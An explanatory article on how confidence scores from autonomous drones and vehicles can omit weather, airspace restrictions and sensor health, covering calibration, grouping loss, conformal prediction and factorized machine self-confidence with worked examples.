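# When a Machine's Confidence Leaves Out Weather, Airspace and Sensor Health

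## What a confidence score covers and what it can leave out

Autonomous vehicles and drones act on estimates, such as how likely it is that the shape ahead is a pedestrian or that the battery will last the trip. A *confidence score* is a machine's reported estimate of how likely an output is to be correct or a task is to succeed. Software calculates the score from a model, a simplified description of the vehicle and its surroundings, so the score can reflect only the conditions in that model, called *modelled factors*. An *omitted factor* affects the outcome but is not included in the calculation.

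A delivery drone's planner might report 95% confidence for a flight to a customer and back. A common way to get this number is to simulate the flight many times, slightly vary uncertain inputs such as route length, battery charge and parcel weight, and calculate the share of runs in which the drone gets home with charge to spare. This calculation leaves out gusts between buildings, a flight restriction issued an hour ago, and a film of water on the camera that guides the landing. The 95% may be a good estimate of whether the battery is big enough, but it omits other factors that affect whether the parcel will arrive, which is probably what the operator wants to know.

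The basis of a real planner can be just as narrow. Illésová, Novák and Beseda (2026), in *Reducing QUBO Complexity in Drone Delivery Through Classical Feasibility Preprocessing*, sort candidate drone missions into feasible and infeasible before an optimiser chooses among them. A mission passes if its parcels weigh no more than 4 kg together and its energy demand stays within 40 units. The energy demand of each leg is

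E = d × (1 + 0.25 W)

where d is the length of the leg in kilometres and W the weight on board in kilograms. A drone that carries a 2 kg parcel to a customer 6 km away and returns empty needs 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 1 = 15 units, and passes easily. The formula gives 15 on a still morning and 15 in a gale, because wind appears nowhere in it. Illésová and colleagues are open about this. They list no-fly zones, weather, wind and battery degradation among the things they left out, and they ask readers to take their results as feasibility "with respect to the implemented model". That is a reasonable way to do research on optimisation. The trouble starts if a product shows the verdict on a screen and drops the qualifier.

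### Three forms of reported confidence

The narrowest kind of confidence score applies to a single object. A camera, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feeds a detector, which draws a box around part of the scene and attaches a label and a number, such as "pedestrian, 0.92". This *perception score* covers whether the label is right. It doesn't measure whether the detector found everything, since a missed object has no box and no score. On a foggy street, a detector can therefore miss objects and still give high scores to the few it finds.

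A *feasibility score* is a confidence score, or a go/no-go verdict, for a whole planned trip or mission. The imagined drone's 95% is one, and so is the pass or fail in the planner above. Roboticists call the calculation behind it *self-assessment*: the machine works out its own ability to complete a given task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide it into five parts, with an autonomous delivery robot as their running example:

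- the expected outcome of the task;
- the quality of the solver, the algorithm that chooses the robot's actions;
- the validity of the model and its data;
- the match between the robot's objective and what the user intended;
- the robot's past experience with similar tasks.

They explain in detail how to calculate the parts for the expected outcome and the solver, but leave others for future development, including model validity, where an omitted factor ought to show up. This is not surprising, because software that grades its own model needs some information about the world that did not come from that model. Two of the same researchers, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), had already argued in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* that a robot that assesses its own limits deserves trust if the measure reflects how well its models, data and assumptions fit the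 task.

Many machines report no confidence score. A driver-assistance system that stays engaged in heavy rain without a warning gives the driver reason to think it can handle the conditions. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, define an "assurance" as any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that can raise or lower a user's trust, which is broad enough to include silence. Their survey covers assurances that engineers build on purpose, whereas silence is usually the default. How reliable this silence is as a signal depends on *degradation detection*, the software that detects when sensing has become too poor and alerts the operator or restricts the system. If that software misses the problem, a healthy system and a failing one look the same to the driver. US investigations of Tesla have focused on missing warnings of this kind.

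### Calibration, design conditions, sensor health and over-trust

*Calibration* is agreement between reported confidence and observed success. If a planner reports 90% confidence for each of a thousand flights and about 900 succeed, it is well calibrated at that level. It is overconfident if only 700 succeed. Calibration is measured across all the flights, so a well-calibrated planner can still give a misleading score for one flight on a windy evening.

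The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system to work. The term comes from road vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its wording from SAE J3016, which defines levels of driving automation. The entry *operational design domain* in an online version of another vocabulary, ISO 14812, gives the example of a feature designed for low-speed traffic on controlled-access freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. A drone's domain might be daylight, light wind and unrestricted airspace. Test results from inside the domain are weak evidence of performance outside it, so it matters whether the machine can detect that it has left. The University of York's safety guidance, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, calls for developers to demonstrate that the vehicle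 detects when its defined conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, if necessary by handing control back to a human driver.

That detection depends in turn on *sensor health*, meaning whether a sensor delivers data of the quality the software assumes. A camera with frost on its lens is in poor health, even though its electronics work and it may still send images at the normal rate.

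*Over-trust* means relying on a system more than its actual performance in the present conditions warrants. An operator who sees 95% on the screen and skips the weather check is over-trusting the planner. Israelsen and Ahmed call over-reliance "misuse", an older term from automation research, and distinguish it from disuse, where people switch off a machine that would have served them well. A warning that appears too often can cause disuse, so adding warnings does not always help. Experiments with operators are needed to learn how people respond to a displayed score.

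### How weather, airspace and sensor health differ

Weather varies continuously, and any value that a planner holds for it is a forecast or a recent measurement with some error. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty*, write this down for wind as

W(t) = Ŵ(t − τ) + ΔW, with |ΔW| ≤ ε

Here W(t) is the true wind now, Ŵ(t − τ) is the drone's estimate from τ seconds ago, and ΔW is the error, which the model assumes to be no larger than ε. The bound ε depends on the quality of the estimate, the noise in the sensors and the time since the last reliable update. With this bound, the planner can hold back enough battery to cover the error. But the bound is an assumption, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not predict sudden strong gusts.

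An airspace restriction is a legal fact that either applies at a given place and time or does not, and extra battery reserve does not change that. A drone can complete a forbidden flight without any technical difficulty, and whether that flight counts as a success depends on how the planner's designers defined success. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) temporarily closes areas for reasons such as wildfires, major sporting events and national security. The FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions (TFRs)* tells pilots to check the official notices before every flight. The Air Safety Institute, which publishes guidance for pilots, warns that some restrictions come with little or no notice and advises pilots to call for updates once airborne.

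Airspace rules can change within a day, as two cases from El Paso, Texas, show. In February 2026 the FAA closed the airspace over the city for a planned ten days. A controller told a pilot that the tower had learned of the closure 30 minutes to an hour earlier, and the agency lifted it the next morning, Tsui, Mendoza and colleagues (2026) reported in *FAA lifts El Paso airspace closure, citing ‘no threat to commercial aviation’*. In October federal agencies announced a drone restriction along the Mexican border that took effect the same day, according to Lopez (2026) in *New temporary drone restriction set for U.S.-Mexico border*, so airspace data that a planner downloaded that morning would have been wrong by evening. The restriction reached 400 feet up and 1.15 miles north of the border, and Gallegos (2026) found in *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions* that it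 was already affecting local operators.

Sensor health differs from the other problems because the machine needs its sensors to notice them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of camera, lidar and radar faults, groups the causes into hardware, environment, misalignment, software and combinations of these. It follows a safety standard, ISO 26262, in separating a fault from an error and a failure. For a drone, water on a lens would be the fault, a wrong distance to a power line would be the error, and not steering clear of the line would be the failure. Strictly, ISO 26262 reserves "fault" for equipment defects, and another standard, on performance limits, covers interference from rain or fog. The review counts both as faults because both corrupt the data. Rain is therefore both weather the drone must fly through and a cause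 of sensor faults.

### Four ways a factor goes missing

In the simplest case, a factor is *absent from the model*, as wind is from the energy formula above. *Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery in Wind-Uncertain Environments* (2026) reports that most existing routing methods assume static or deterministic energy use, which would make this omission common in drone planning. Li and colleagues replayed wind records from a weather station over synthetic delivery maps and compared several planners with full batteries. The planner that ignored wind completed 58.7% of its missions, and in 19.6% a drone could not get back safely. Their own planner, which used updated wind estimates and safety margins, completed 86.5% and had 2.8% failed returns. The remaining missions in each case ended in a safe abort. Because the flights were simulated on synthetic maps, the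 direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

Sometimes nobody can include a relevant factor in the score. In January 2026 the FAA banned drones from flying within 3,000 feet of certain federal facilities and vehicles. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026) argued on behalf of a photojournalist that pilots had no way to check in advance whether an unmarked immigration-enforcement car was nearby. The trade site DroneXL (2026) reported that the restriction did not appear on the FAA's map or in the apps that pilots use to check airspace. A planner with access to every published map could therefore still have approved an illegal flight. The FAA later withdrew the ban and issued an advisory without penalties, according to the lawyers' own account, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of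 the Press' *Journalist’s lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles*.

A factor may also be *present with a stale or wrong value*. One planner in the wind simulations read the wind at the start of the mission and used that value to the end. It did better than the planners with no wind data, but it could not respond to changes during the flight. A similar problem arose with airspace in 2018, when the FAA restricted drones around a Texas stadium during the NFL draft. *Drone pilots are not special, but airspace can be*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that the FAA's website showed no graphic of the restriction and vendors received no map file, so nothing appeared where drone pilots normally look. An app without that file would run its airspace check and return the wrong result. A stale value can also make software too cautious. If an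 app had stored the ten-day closure over El Paso, it would have kept drones on the ground long after the FAA reopened the airspace.

A system can have the correct value and still misjudge its effect on the outcome. For example, Li and colleagues point out that a multirotor drone uses energy to resist side wind, because it has to tilt and redistribute its thrust to hold its line. Their simulated drone flies at 12 metres per second through the air and draws 180 watts in cruise, so a 3 km leg in still air takes 250 seconds and uses 12.5 watt-hours. If a wind of 8 metres per second blows exactly from the side, a planner that considers only headwind and tailwind counts both as zero and still estimates 12.5 watt-hours. But the real drone must point partly into the wind, which cuts its speed along the route to about 8.9 metres per second, and the leg uses roughly 16.8 watt-hours before any allowance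 for the extra thrust. The estimate is about a quarter below the true figure even though the wind reading was right, so a better weather feed would not have corrected it.

A factor is hardest to catch when the component that measures it has failed, as when a drone judges visibility from a camera with a dirty lens. *VALISENS* (2025), a multi-sensor system for automated driving, includes a classifier that checks for bad weather, a lens blocked by dirt, ice or fogging, and permanent defects of the imager. But the classifier works from the camera's own images, so it can recognise only problems that are visible in them. If a camera has shifted slightly on its mount, its images may still be clear even though it points in the wrong direction. Combining several sensors does not fully solve the problem, since Possenti and colleagues note that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it.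 They describe one diagnostic method that checks camera and lidar against the radar, on the assumption that the radar has no fault.

A machine can sometimes detect a factor missing from its confidence score by noticing that factor's effects. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a simulated delivery robot compared its observations with its model's predictions during the task, and reassessed its confidence when a statistical test flagged a mismatch. This could reveal a headwind that the planner ignored, because the battery would drain faster than the model predicted. It would not reveal a new flight restriction, which onboard sensors can't detect. A failing sensor might trigger the test with wild readings, or it might give plausible but wrong readings that leave the score unchanged.

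## How a score can be right on average and wrong on the day

A confidence score is a *conditional probability*, the chance of success given certain information. If a planner uses route length, battery charge and parcel weight, its score estimates how often flights with those values succeed. Wind is not among the inputs, so the score averages over the wind conditions on past flights.

Take an invented fleet that makes the same number of flights every day, on one route and with one load. On calm days, which make up 80% of the year, 98% of flights succeed. On windy days, the other 20%, 83% succeed. The average over the year is

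0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.83 = 0.784 + 0.166 = 0.95

A planner that reports 95% confidence for every flight can be perfectly calibrated over the year and still be 12 points too high on windy days and 3 points too low on calm ones. The errors cancel if calm days are four times as common. An auditor who compared only the year's reports with the year's outcomes would miss the problem. To find it, the auditor would need a record of the wind for each flight and would have to check calibration separately for windy and calm days.

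The same problem comes up in medicine and lending. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying. Those scores are perfectly calibrated for the group, but its creditworthy members still lose out.

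Statisticians call this error *grouping loss*, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers that have a lot of it. Under squared error, grouping loss is the variance of the true success rates among cases that share a score. For the invented fleet it is 0.80 × 0.03² + 0.20 × 0.12² = 0.0036. The square root is 0.06, so the score has a root-mean-square error of 6 points even though its average error is zero.

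A single flight cannot reveal the error, because a drone that crashes after a 95% report may have been one of the unlucky 5%. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, a white paper from a Fraunhofer software institute, makes the general point that nobody can evaluate an uncertainty estimate on its own. Analysts have to compare a set of estimates with the errors that occurred.

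### A change in the mix of days

Suppose the operator moves the fleet to a coast where 60% of days are windy. If w is the share of windy days, average success is

0.98 − 0.15 w

which gives 95% inland, where w = 0.20, and 89% on the coast. The planner still reports 95%. The drones, the software and the effect of wind on a flight are all the same as before, but the score is now 6 points too high on average as well as 12 points too high in wind. A planner that reported 98% on calm days and 83% on windy ones would have stayed calibrated through the move, because those two figures do not depend on how often each kind of day occurs.

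The operator would be slow to notice the drop. It should expect five or six failures in the first 50 coastal flights, compared with two or three if the report were right. But even a fleet with a true success rate of 95% has about a one in ten chance of five or more failures in 50 flights, so an analyst might well attribute the result to bad luck.

### What an unchecked assumption does to a score

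In the fleet example, the success rate in wind is a given. Designers often have no such figure. They can say only that the score holds if certain assumptions do, for instance that the wind is below a limit, the airspace is open and the cameras are clean. Let p be the chance of success when the assumptions hold, and q the chance that they hold. When they fail, flights succeed with some unknown probability r. Then

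true success = p q + r (1 − q)

Since r is between 0 and 1, the true chance of success is between pq and pq + (1 − q). With p = 0.95 and q = 0.90, that is 85.5% to 95.5%. The range is 10 points wide because there is a 10% chance that the assumptions are wrong. A planner that reports p as if the assumptions were certain shows 95%, which could be up to 0.5 points too low or 9.5 points too high.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived the same lower limit for safety assessments. Suppose an expert has doubt x about the claim that a system's failure probability is below y. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and always fails if it is false, so the overall chance of failure is x + y − xy. A doubt of 0.10 and a failure probability of 0.05 give a 14.5% chance of failure, or 85.5% success. If engineers then improve the battery model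 until y falls to 0.001, but the doubt stays at 0.10, the worst case is still about 10% failure, so past a certain point, more work on the modelled factors barely reduces the worst-case chance of failure.

Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 safety experts how often a safety system would fail when called upon. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100, yet their answers implied an average rate of 1 in 100 because they allowed a small chance that it was much higher.

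The lower limit assumes that every flight fails once an assumption breaks, which is usually too pessimistic. Strigini (2025), in slides for a dependable computing workshop, notes the value of a weaker backup claim that still holds if the main claim is wrong. If tests show that at least half of flights succeed even outside the assumptions, r is at least 0.5 and the lower limit rises from 85.5% to 90.5%. For the inland fleet, r is exactly 0.83, so the range shrinks to a single figure, 95%.

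Someone also has to estimate q, the chance that the assumptions hold. A single figure for the whole year has the same fault as the constant 95% report, because the assumptions are much less likely to hold on a stormy evening. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose calculating q during the mission. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. A mathematical proof about a model of the vehicle guarantees that it will keep track of the pipe and avoid obstacles as long as certain assumptions hold, for example about the error in its distance readings. Within the model p is 1, so q is the lower limit on the chance of mission success. Monitors on the vehicle would keep updating q. The paper sets out a plan and does not test the monitors.

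### One storm, several broken assumptions

A planner with separate probabilities for weather, airspace and sensors might multiply them to get q. If each assumption holds on 90% of days, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. This is right only if the three are *independent*, meaning that the state of one carries no information about the others. But a single storm can bring wind above the drone's limit, leave water on its lens and lead the authorities to close the airspace for rescue helicopters. The table shows how much the result depends on how often the failures coincide. In every row, each assumption fails on 10% of days.

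| How the bad days overlap | All three hold | All three fail together | Lower limit on success (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same day | 70% | 0% | 66.5% |
| Independently | 72.9% | 0.1% | 69.3% |
| Always on the same stormy days | 90% | 10% | 85.5% |

If storms cause all the failures, multiplying the probabilities makes flights look riskier over the year than they are, and the operator cancels good ones. The error is more dangerous for joint failures, because multiplying puts the chance of losing all three components at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10. This matters wherever one component is meant to cover for another. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2022) describes a design for self-driving cars that assumes different classes of sensor fail independently. Its example is a camera dazzled by the sun while the radar keeps working.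 The assumption is reasonable for sunlight, but weather that degrades both sensors would leave the car with less backup than its designers had counted on.

Multiplication can also make the score too high for a particular flight. Suppose the drone tolerates strong wind, so the planner's weather check passes on a stormy morning. If the planner then multiplies the yearly figures of 90% for airspace and 90% for sensors, it gets 81%, although the storm has made a closure and a wet lens much more likely than usual. Multiplying figures for stormy days instead may again give a fair approximation, but this requires records of how often closures and sensor faults occur in storms.

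Without such records, we can give only a range. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) calculate a lower limit by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100%. This limit holds however the claims are related. Three doubts of 10% leave at least 70% confidence, as in the table's first row. They no longer recommend either this sum or the product for general use in safety arguments, because both give lower figures as more claims are added and take little account of how the argument fits together.

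Ruchkin and colleagues also reject simple multiplication, because one blurred sonar image can cause a missed obstacle, a false alarm or a meaningless distance reading. A follow-up, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), still treats the assumptions as conditionally independent, but suggests modeling their dependence with *copulas*, functions that describe how several quantities vary together.

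### What statistical methods can repair

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so a drone operator could list windy flights, winter flights and flights with an old camera. The algorithm looks for a group in which cases with the same score succeed more or less often than the score implies, adjusts those scores, and repeats until the remaining errors are within a set tolerance. It would move the inland fleet's reports towards 83% for windy flights and 98% for calm ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this correction need not make the scores less accurate overall.

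Each past flight needs a recorded outcome and enough information to show which groups it belonged to, and each group has to be reasonably common. In the paper's simplest bound, the number of past cases needed grows slowly with the number of groups but with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Halving that share multiplies the number needed by 64. The paper later improves this bound, but a rare combination, such as freezing fog during a temporary closure, may never have enough recorded flights.

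*Conformal prediction* attaches a range to a prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a flight will use 20 watt-hours. The operator takes 99 past flights that weren't used to build the model, works out how far off each prediction was, and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 3 watt-hours, the range is 17 to 23. If the next flight comes from the same mix of conditions as the past ones, its energy use has at least a 90% chance of falling inside a range built this way, however poor the model is.

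A move to the coast breaks that condition. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) repairs the method by weighting each past case by how common its conditions are in the new setting compared with the old. In the invented fleet, a windy inland flight gets a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3 and a calm one 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. Applying these weights to the inland success record gives 89%, the true coastal average. But by the paper's rule of thumb, 100 inland flights weighted this way provide only as much information as 50 unweighted ones.

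Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with a target of 90%. On data like the training data, the ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time. On a test set with a different mix of conditions, this fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the exact ratios and 91.0% with ratios estimated from the data. These figures are averages over 5,000 random splits, so chance does not explain the differences. However, the researchers created the shift by resampling the same measurements, so the relationship between conditions and noise could not change, and the new set could not contain conditions absent from the original data. Both could happen in a real move to the coast, where salt might wear down the motors and there might be gusts that never occur inland.

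The operator also has to know how the mix has changed, which requires a log of coastal wind but not of coastal outcomes. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) removes the need to specify a single shift, because its guarantee covers every shift in a class that the operator chooses beforehand.

Barber and colleagues studied the limits of such guarantees. Ideally, a 95% range would be right 95% of the time for every exact combination of conditions, such as a wind of 7.31 metres per second from one particular direction. Earlier work had proved that when conditions vary continuously, no method can achieve this without assumptions about the data, unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. We can never use a finite log to rule out a sudden change in the drone's behaviour at exactly that wind speed.

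A weaker aim is for the ranges to hold for 95% of flights in any group that makes up at least a tenth of all flights, without naming the groups in advance. One crude solution is to use ranges that hold for 99.5% of all flights. Even if every miss fell in one such group, the misses would be at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, so the ranges have to be very wide. Useful guarantees are possible if the operator names a limited set of groups in advance. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still describes the limits on conditional guarantees as fundamental.

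An operator can calibrate by wind band or type of drone, but only if its records include those details. If the inland log has no wind column, a calm flight and a windy flight look identical in it, so any method must give them the same score. Their true success rates are 98% and 83%, so that score is wrong by at least 7.5 points for one of them. Reweighting also fails, because it works only if the relationship between recorded conditions and outcomes stays fixed. On the coast, the recorded conditions look the same, but success has dropped from 95% to 89%. Coastal outcomes would eventually bring the reported average down to 89%, but the score still would not show which flights to cancel.

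Measuring battery drain early in the flight could still recover part of the missing information. Monitoring also fails when a factor leaves no such trace. Jha and colleagues give the example of software that cannot detect red cars. It predicts no red cars and detects none, so it registers no prediction error until the vehicle hits one.

### Model fit, data quality and scope compliance

Research on uncertainty in machine learning usually separates *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness that nobody can remove, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this research has paid little attention to the underlying sources of uncertainty or to the effect of data quality on a prediction. For someone deciding what to monitor on a drone, a division that Kläs and his co-author Vollmer proposed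 in 2018 is more useful, because each part needs a different check:

- *Model fit* concerns the error that remains when a model works on good data in the conditions for which engineers built it. They estimate it on test data that they kept out of training.
- *Data quality* concerns the extra error from poor input, such as a dark or blurred image. Tests on degraded inputs can measure the effect, and the machine then has to judge the quality of its current input.
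- *Scope compliance* is the likelihood that the model is operating in its intended setting. A system tested on German traffic signs is outside its scope on US roads. The setting can also change around a model: Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or dropped more than 40 traffic signs in 2017.

Weather affects all three. An energy model that underestimates the extra energy needed in a side wind has poor fit, rain on a lens lowers data quality, and a gale stronger than any in the test data puts the flight out of scope. Sensor health mainly affects data quality, but it also affects the scope check, because software that confirms the setting with satellite positioning and a thermometer can't do so if either fails.

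Airspace fits Kläs's scheme less well. Kläs was writing about individual data-driven components, and an airspace closure doesn't blur images or make battery estimates less accurate. It fits only if the output in question is the go/no-go verdict for the whole trip. A new closure is then a failure of scope compliance, like a new traffic sign, because the rules changed after someone collected the data. A corrupt or incomplete airspace file is a data quality problem.

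Kläs also explains how a learned model can lose information that would have revealed its uncertainty. Low image resolution, for example, is a good indication that the model's answer may be wrong, but many training methods discard this information because it doesn't help the model recognise the object in the image. One remedy is to estimate uncertainty in a separate model. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes *uncertainty wrappers*, which do this with one model for input quality and another for scope.

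### When an omission changes the decision

Every model omits something. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 2* explains that machines need simplified models because real operations are too complex to process in detail. A score can still pass this test, because some omissions matter much more than others. A practical way to tell which ones matter is to ask whether the missing factor would have changed what the operator did.

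Suppose a successful flight earns the invented fleet's operator 1 unit and a failed one costs 9. A flight is then worth making if its chance of success is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. With a constant report of 95%, the operator flies every day. On calm days the true figure of 98% leads to the same choice, so the omission does no harm. On windy days a flight loses money on average:

0.83 × 1 − 0.17 × 9 = −0.70

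Inland, the fleet still earns 0.50 units per scheduled flight, but it would earn 0.64 if it stayed on the ground on windy days. On the coast, it loses 0.10 units per scheduled flight, but with a wind check it would earn 0.32. If the fleet lost only 4 units per failure, the threshold would be 80%. Flying would then be the right choice on both calm and windy days, so the missing wind data would not affect the decision.

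The range from 85.5% to 95.5% works in the same way. With a threshold of 80%, the operator can launch without checking the assumptions any further. A threshold of 90% falls inside the range, so a check may be worthwhile. An airspace closure is more extreme because, if only a legal flight counts as a success, it reduces the probability to zero, below any threshold.

A model can also be inaccurate and still safe. Jha and colleagues ask that any behaviour that looks safe in the model also be safe in the real world, but not the reverse. A planner that treated every day as windy would err on the side of caution, but the hypothetical fleet would never fly with a 90% threshold.

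Ruchkin and colleagues shorten the list of assumptions by considering only those that matter at a given moment. Once the underwater vehicle has detected an obstacle, the assumption that it never misses one is temporarily irrelevant. When it hasn't detected any, errors in the measured distance to an obstacle don't affect its steering.

These tests all need at least a rough idea of what the missing factor does, and people sometimes have that idea before anyone has a number for it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers were seriously worried about how the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, would perform at low temperatures, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. The engineers had no precise failure probability for a cold launch, but their worry was reason enough to ask whether the temperature should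 change the decision.

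## Simulations of drones and robots that estimate their own chance of success

An operator with no records of flights in windy weather can simulate such flights by adding wind to the model of the drone. Researchers have built robots that run such simulations themselves and report the result to a supervisor before they set off. Israelsen and colleagues developed a five-part scheme, *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence*, to try to identify what else the supervisor needs to know before relying on that result.

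### Five factors that depend on one another

The running example is a truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck's software has a model of how the truck and the gang move, a planner that chooses the turns, and a reward for arriving uncaught. A supervisor who doesn't know how the software works has to approve or cancel each trip. Each of the five factors measures a different possible weakness.

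| Factor | What it measures | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How good the results of the plan are likely to be | A tighter deadline, or an extra stop far from the goal |
| Solver quality | How good the plan is compared with a stronger planner's | Less searching before the planner picks a route |
| Model quality | How well the model's predictions match reality | A coarser model of how the truck and the gang move |
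| Alignment quality | Whether the task in the software is the one the user wants | Doubt about the supervisor's priorities |
| Past experience | How similar trips have gone | No earlier trips, or a bad record on the same roads |

Outcome assessment is closest to what the supervisor wants to know. The software simulates its plan in its own model, perhaps a thousand times, and compares the results with a minimum set by the user. It takes the plan and the model as given. On a map with several escape routes, a finished plan gave the truck good prospects. When the planner had to stop early, every simulated trip on the same map ended with a negative total reward, and the outcome score was −1, the lowest possible. The score was correct for that bad plan, but a supervisor who saw only the score might have thought the roads were the problem.

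Solver quality is meant to prevent this mistake. It compares the rewards from the truck's planner with those from a slower, trusted planner, and a value of 1 means they do equally well. Since the truck has no time to run the trusted planner, Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict how well that planner would do. In a direct comparison on a map with 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted one, which looked 9 ahead. On a map with 45 intersections, planners that looked 7 or 10 moves ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that looked 25 ahead. A supervisor could learn from solver quality that a planner that worked well in a village is not good enough for a city.

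However, both planners search the same model. The truck relies on roadside sensors to locate the gang, and Israelsen and colleagues mention that designers might not have considered how unusual weather affects these sensors. If rain makes the sensors miss the gang, the truck could drive straight into it. The outcome and solver scores could still be high, because none of the simulated trips included rain. A supervisor who saw a low model score would know to disregard the other two. Without a model score, the supervisor can't distinguish this trip from one where the high scores are right.

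The scheme allows the robot to show all five factors side by side or to report only the lowest. Reporting the lowest is more cautious, but it misses any weakness in a factor that nobody calculated.

Model quality is hard to calculate before a trip. The proposed method estimates how likely the model was to produce the logs of earlier trips, but a truck about to enter a new road network has no such logs. A model can also fit its logs well because both leave out the same thing, as with the fleet whose records had no wind column. Israelsen and colleagues treat whether the model includes everything relevant to the task as a separate question, which they call *coverage* and place under alignment quality. A good measure of coverage should rise when designers add a relevant quantity to the model and fall when they remove one. They know of no technique that can do this yet, so they have no way to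 calculate the low score that a drone planner without airspace data should get.

Past experience could fill part of the gap. If high fuel prices led the gang to wait in ambush instead of giving chase, the truck's model would be wrong, but another truck might already have been ambushed. Similarly, a drone fleet's record of failed returns on one route could lower the score for that route before anyone knew that wind between two buildings was the cause.

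### From simulated missions to a verbal label

The first version of outcome assessment used the total reward from each simulated trip. Designers adjust rewards until a robot behaves as they want, so a total of 400 means little to a supervisor. *Generalized outcome assessment* uses results that people can understand, such as the charge left in the battery or the number of targets visited. The calculation has five steps:

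1. Simulate the mission many times and record the share of runs that end in each outcome.
2. Rank the outcomes from worst to best. For targets visited, more is better, while for arrival times the order is reversed.
3. Choose the minimum acceptable outcome, z*.
4. Add up the acceptable outcomes (the upside) and the unacceptable ones (the downside), giving more weight to those further from the minimum.
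5. Convert the two totals into a score between −1 and 1, and give the score a verbal label.

In the version that Israelsen and colleagues set out, with P(z) as the share of runs that end in outcome z, the formulas are

upside = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), over all z ≥ z*

downside = Σ (z* − z) P(z), over all z < z*

score = (upside − downside) / (upside + downside)

The "+ 1" gives weight to an outcome exactly at the minimum, which would otherwise have none even though the user has called it acceptable. Scores above 0.5 are "very good", those from 0.2 to 0.5 are "good", and those within 0.2 of zero are "fair". Scores between −0.2 and −0.5 are "bad", and those at −0.5 or below are "very bad".

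An invented drone has to photograph targets on a windy day. In simulation it visits 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.15. If the user wants at least 3, the upside is 1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.70 and the downside is 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.65. The score is (0.70 − 0.65)/(0.70 + 0.65), or about 0.04, which is "fair". In calm air the same drone always visits exactly 3 targets, so the downside is zero and the score is 1. The table repeats the calculation for other minimums.

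| Minimum acceptable | Chance of reaching it in wind | Score in wind | Score in calm air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 targets | 85% | 0.77 (very good) | 1 (very good) |
| 3 targets | 55% | 0.04 (fair) | 1 (very good) |
| 4 targets | 15% | −0.82 (very bad) | −1 (very bad) |

The score is not a probability, and two missions with the same chance of success can have different scores. With the same 55% chance of visiting at least 3 targets, the score rises to 0.10 if every success visits exactly 3 and every failure visits 2. If every failure instead visits none, the score falls to −0.42, which is "bad". This is deliberate, since a user may care how badly a mission fails as well as how often. But nobody can check the score by counting successes, as they could with a reported 95% chance of success.

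The score also depends on how the user ranks the outcomes. With only two groups, acceptable and unacceptable, the formula reduces to 2p − 1, where p is the chance of success, so a flight with a 95% chance scores 0.90. Finer groups can give a different score for the same simulated flights.

### A simulated drone in calm air and in wind

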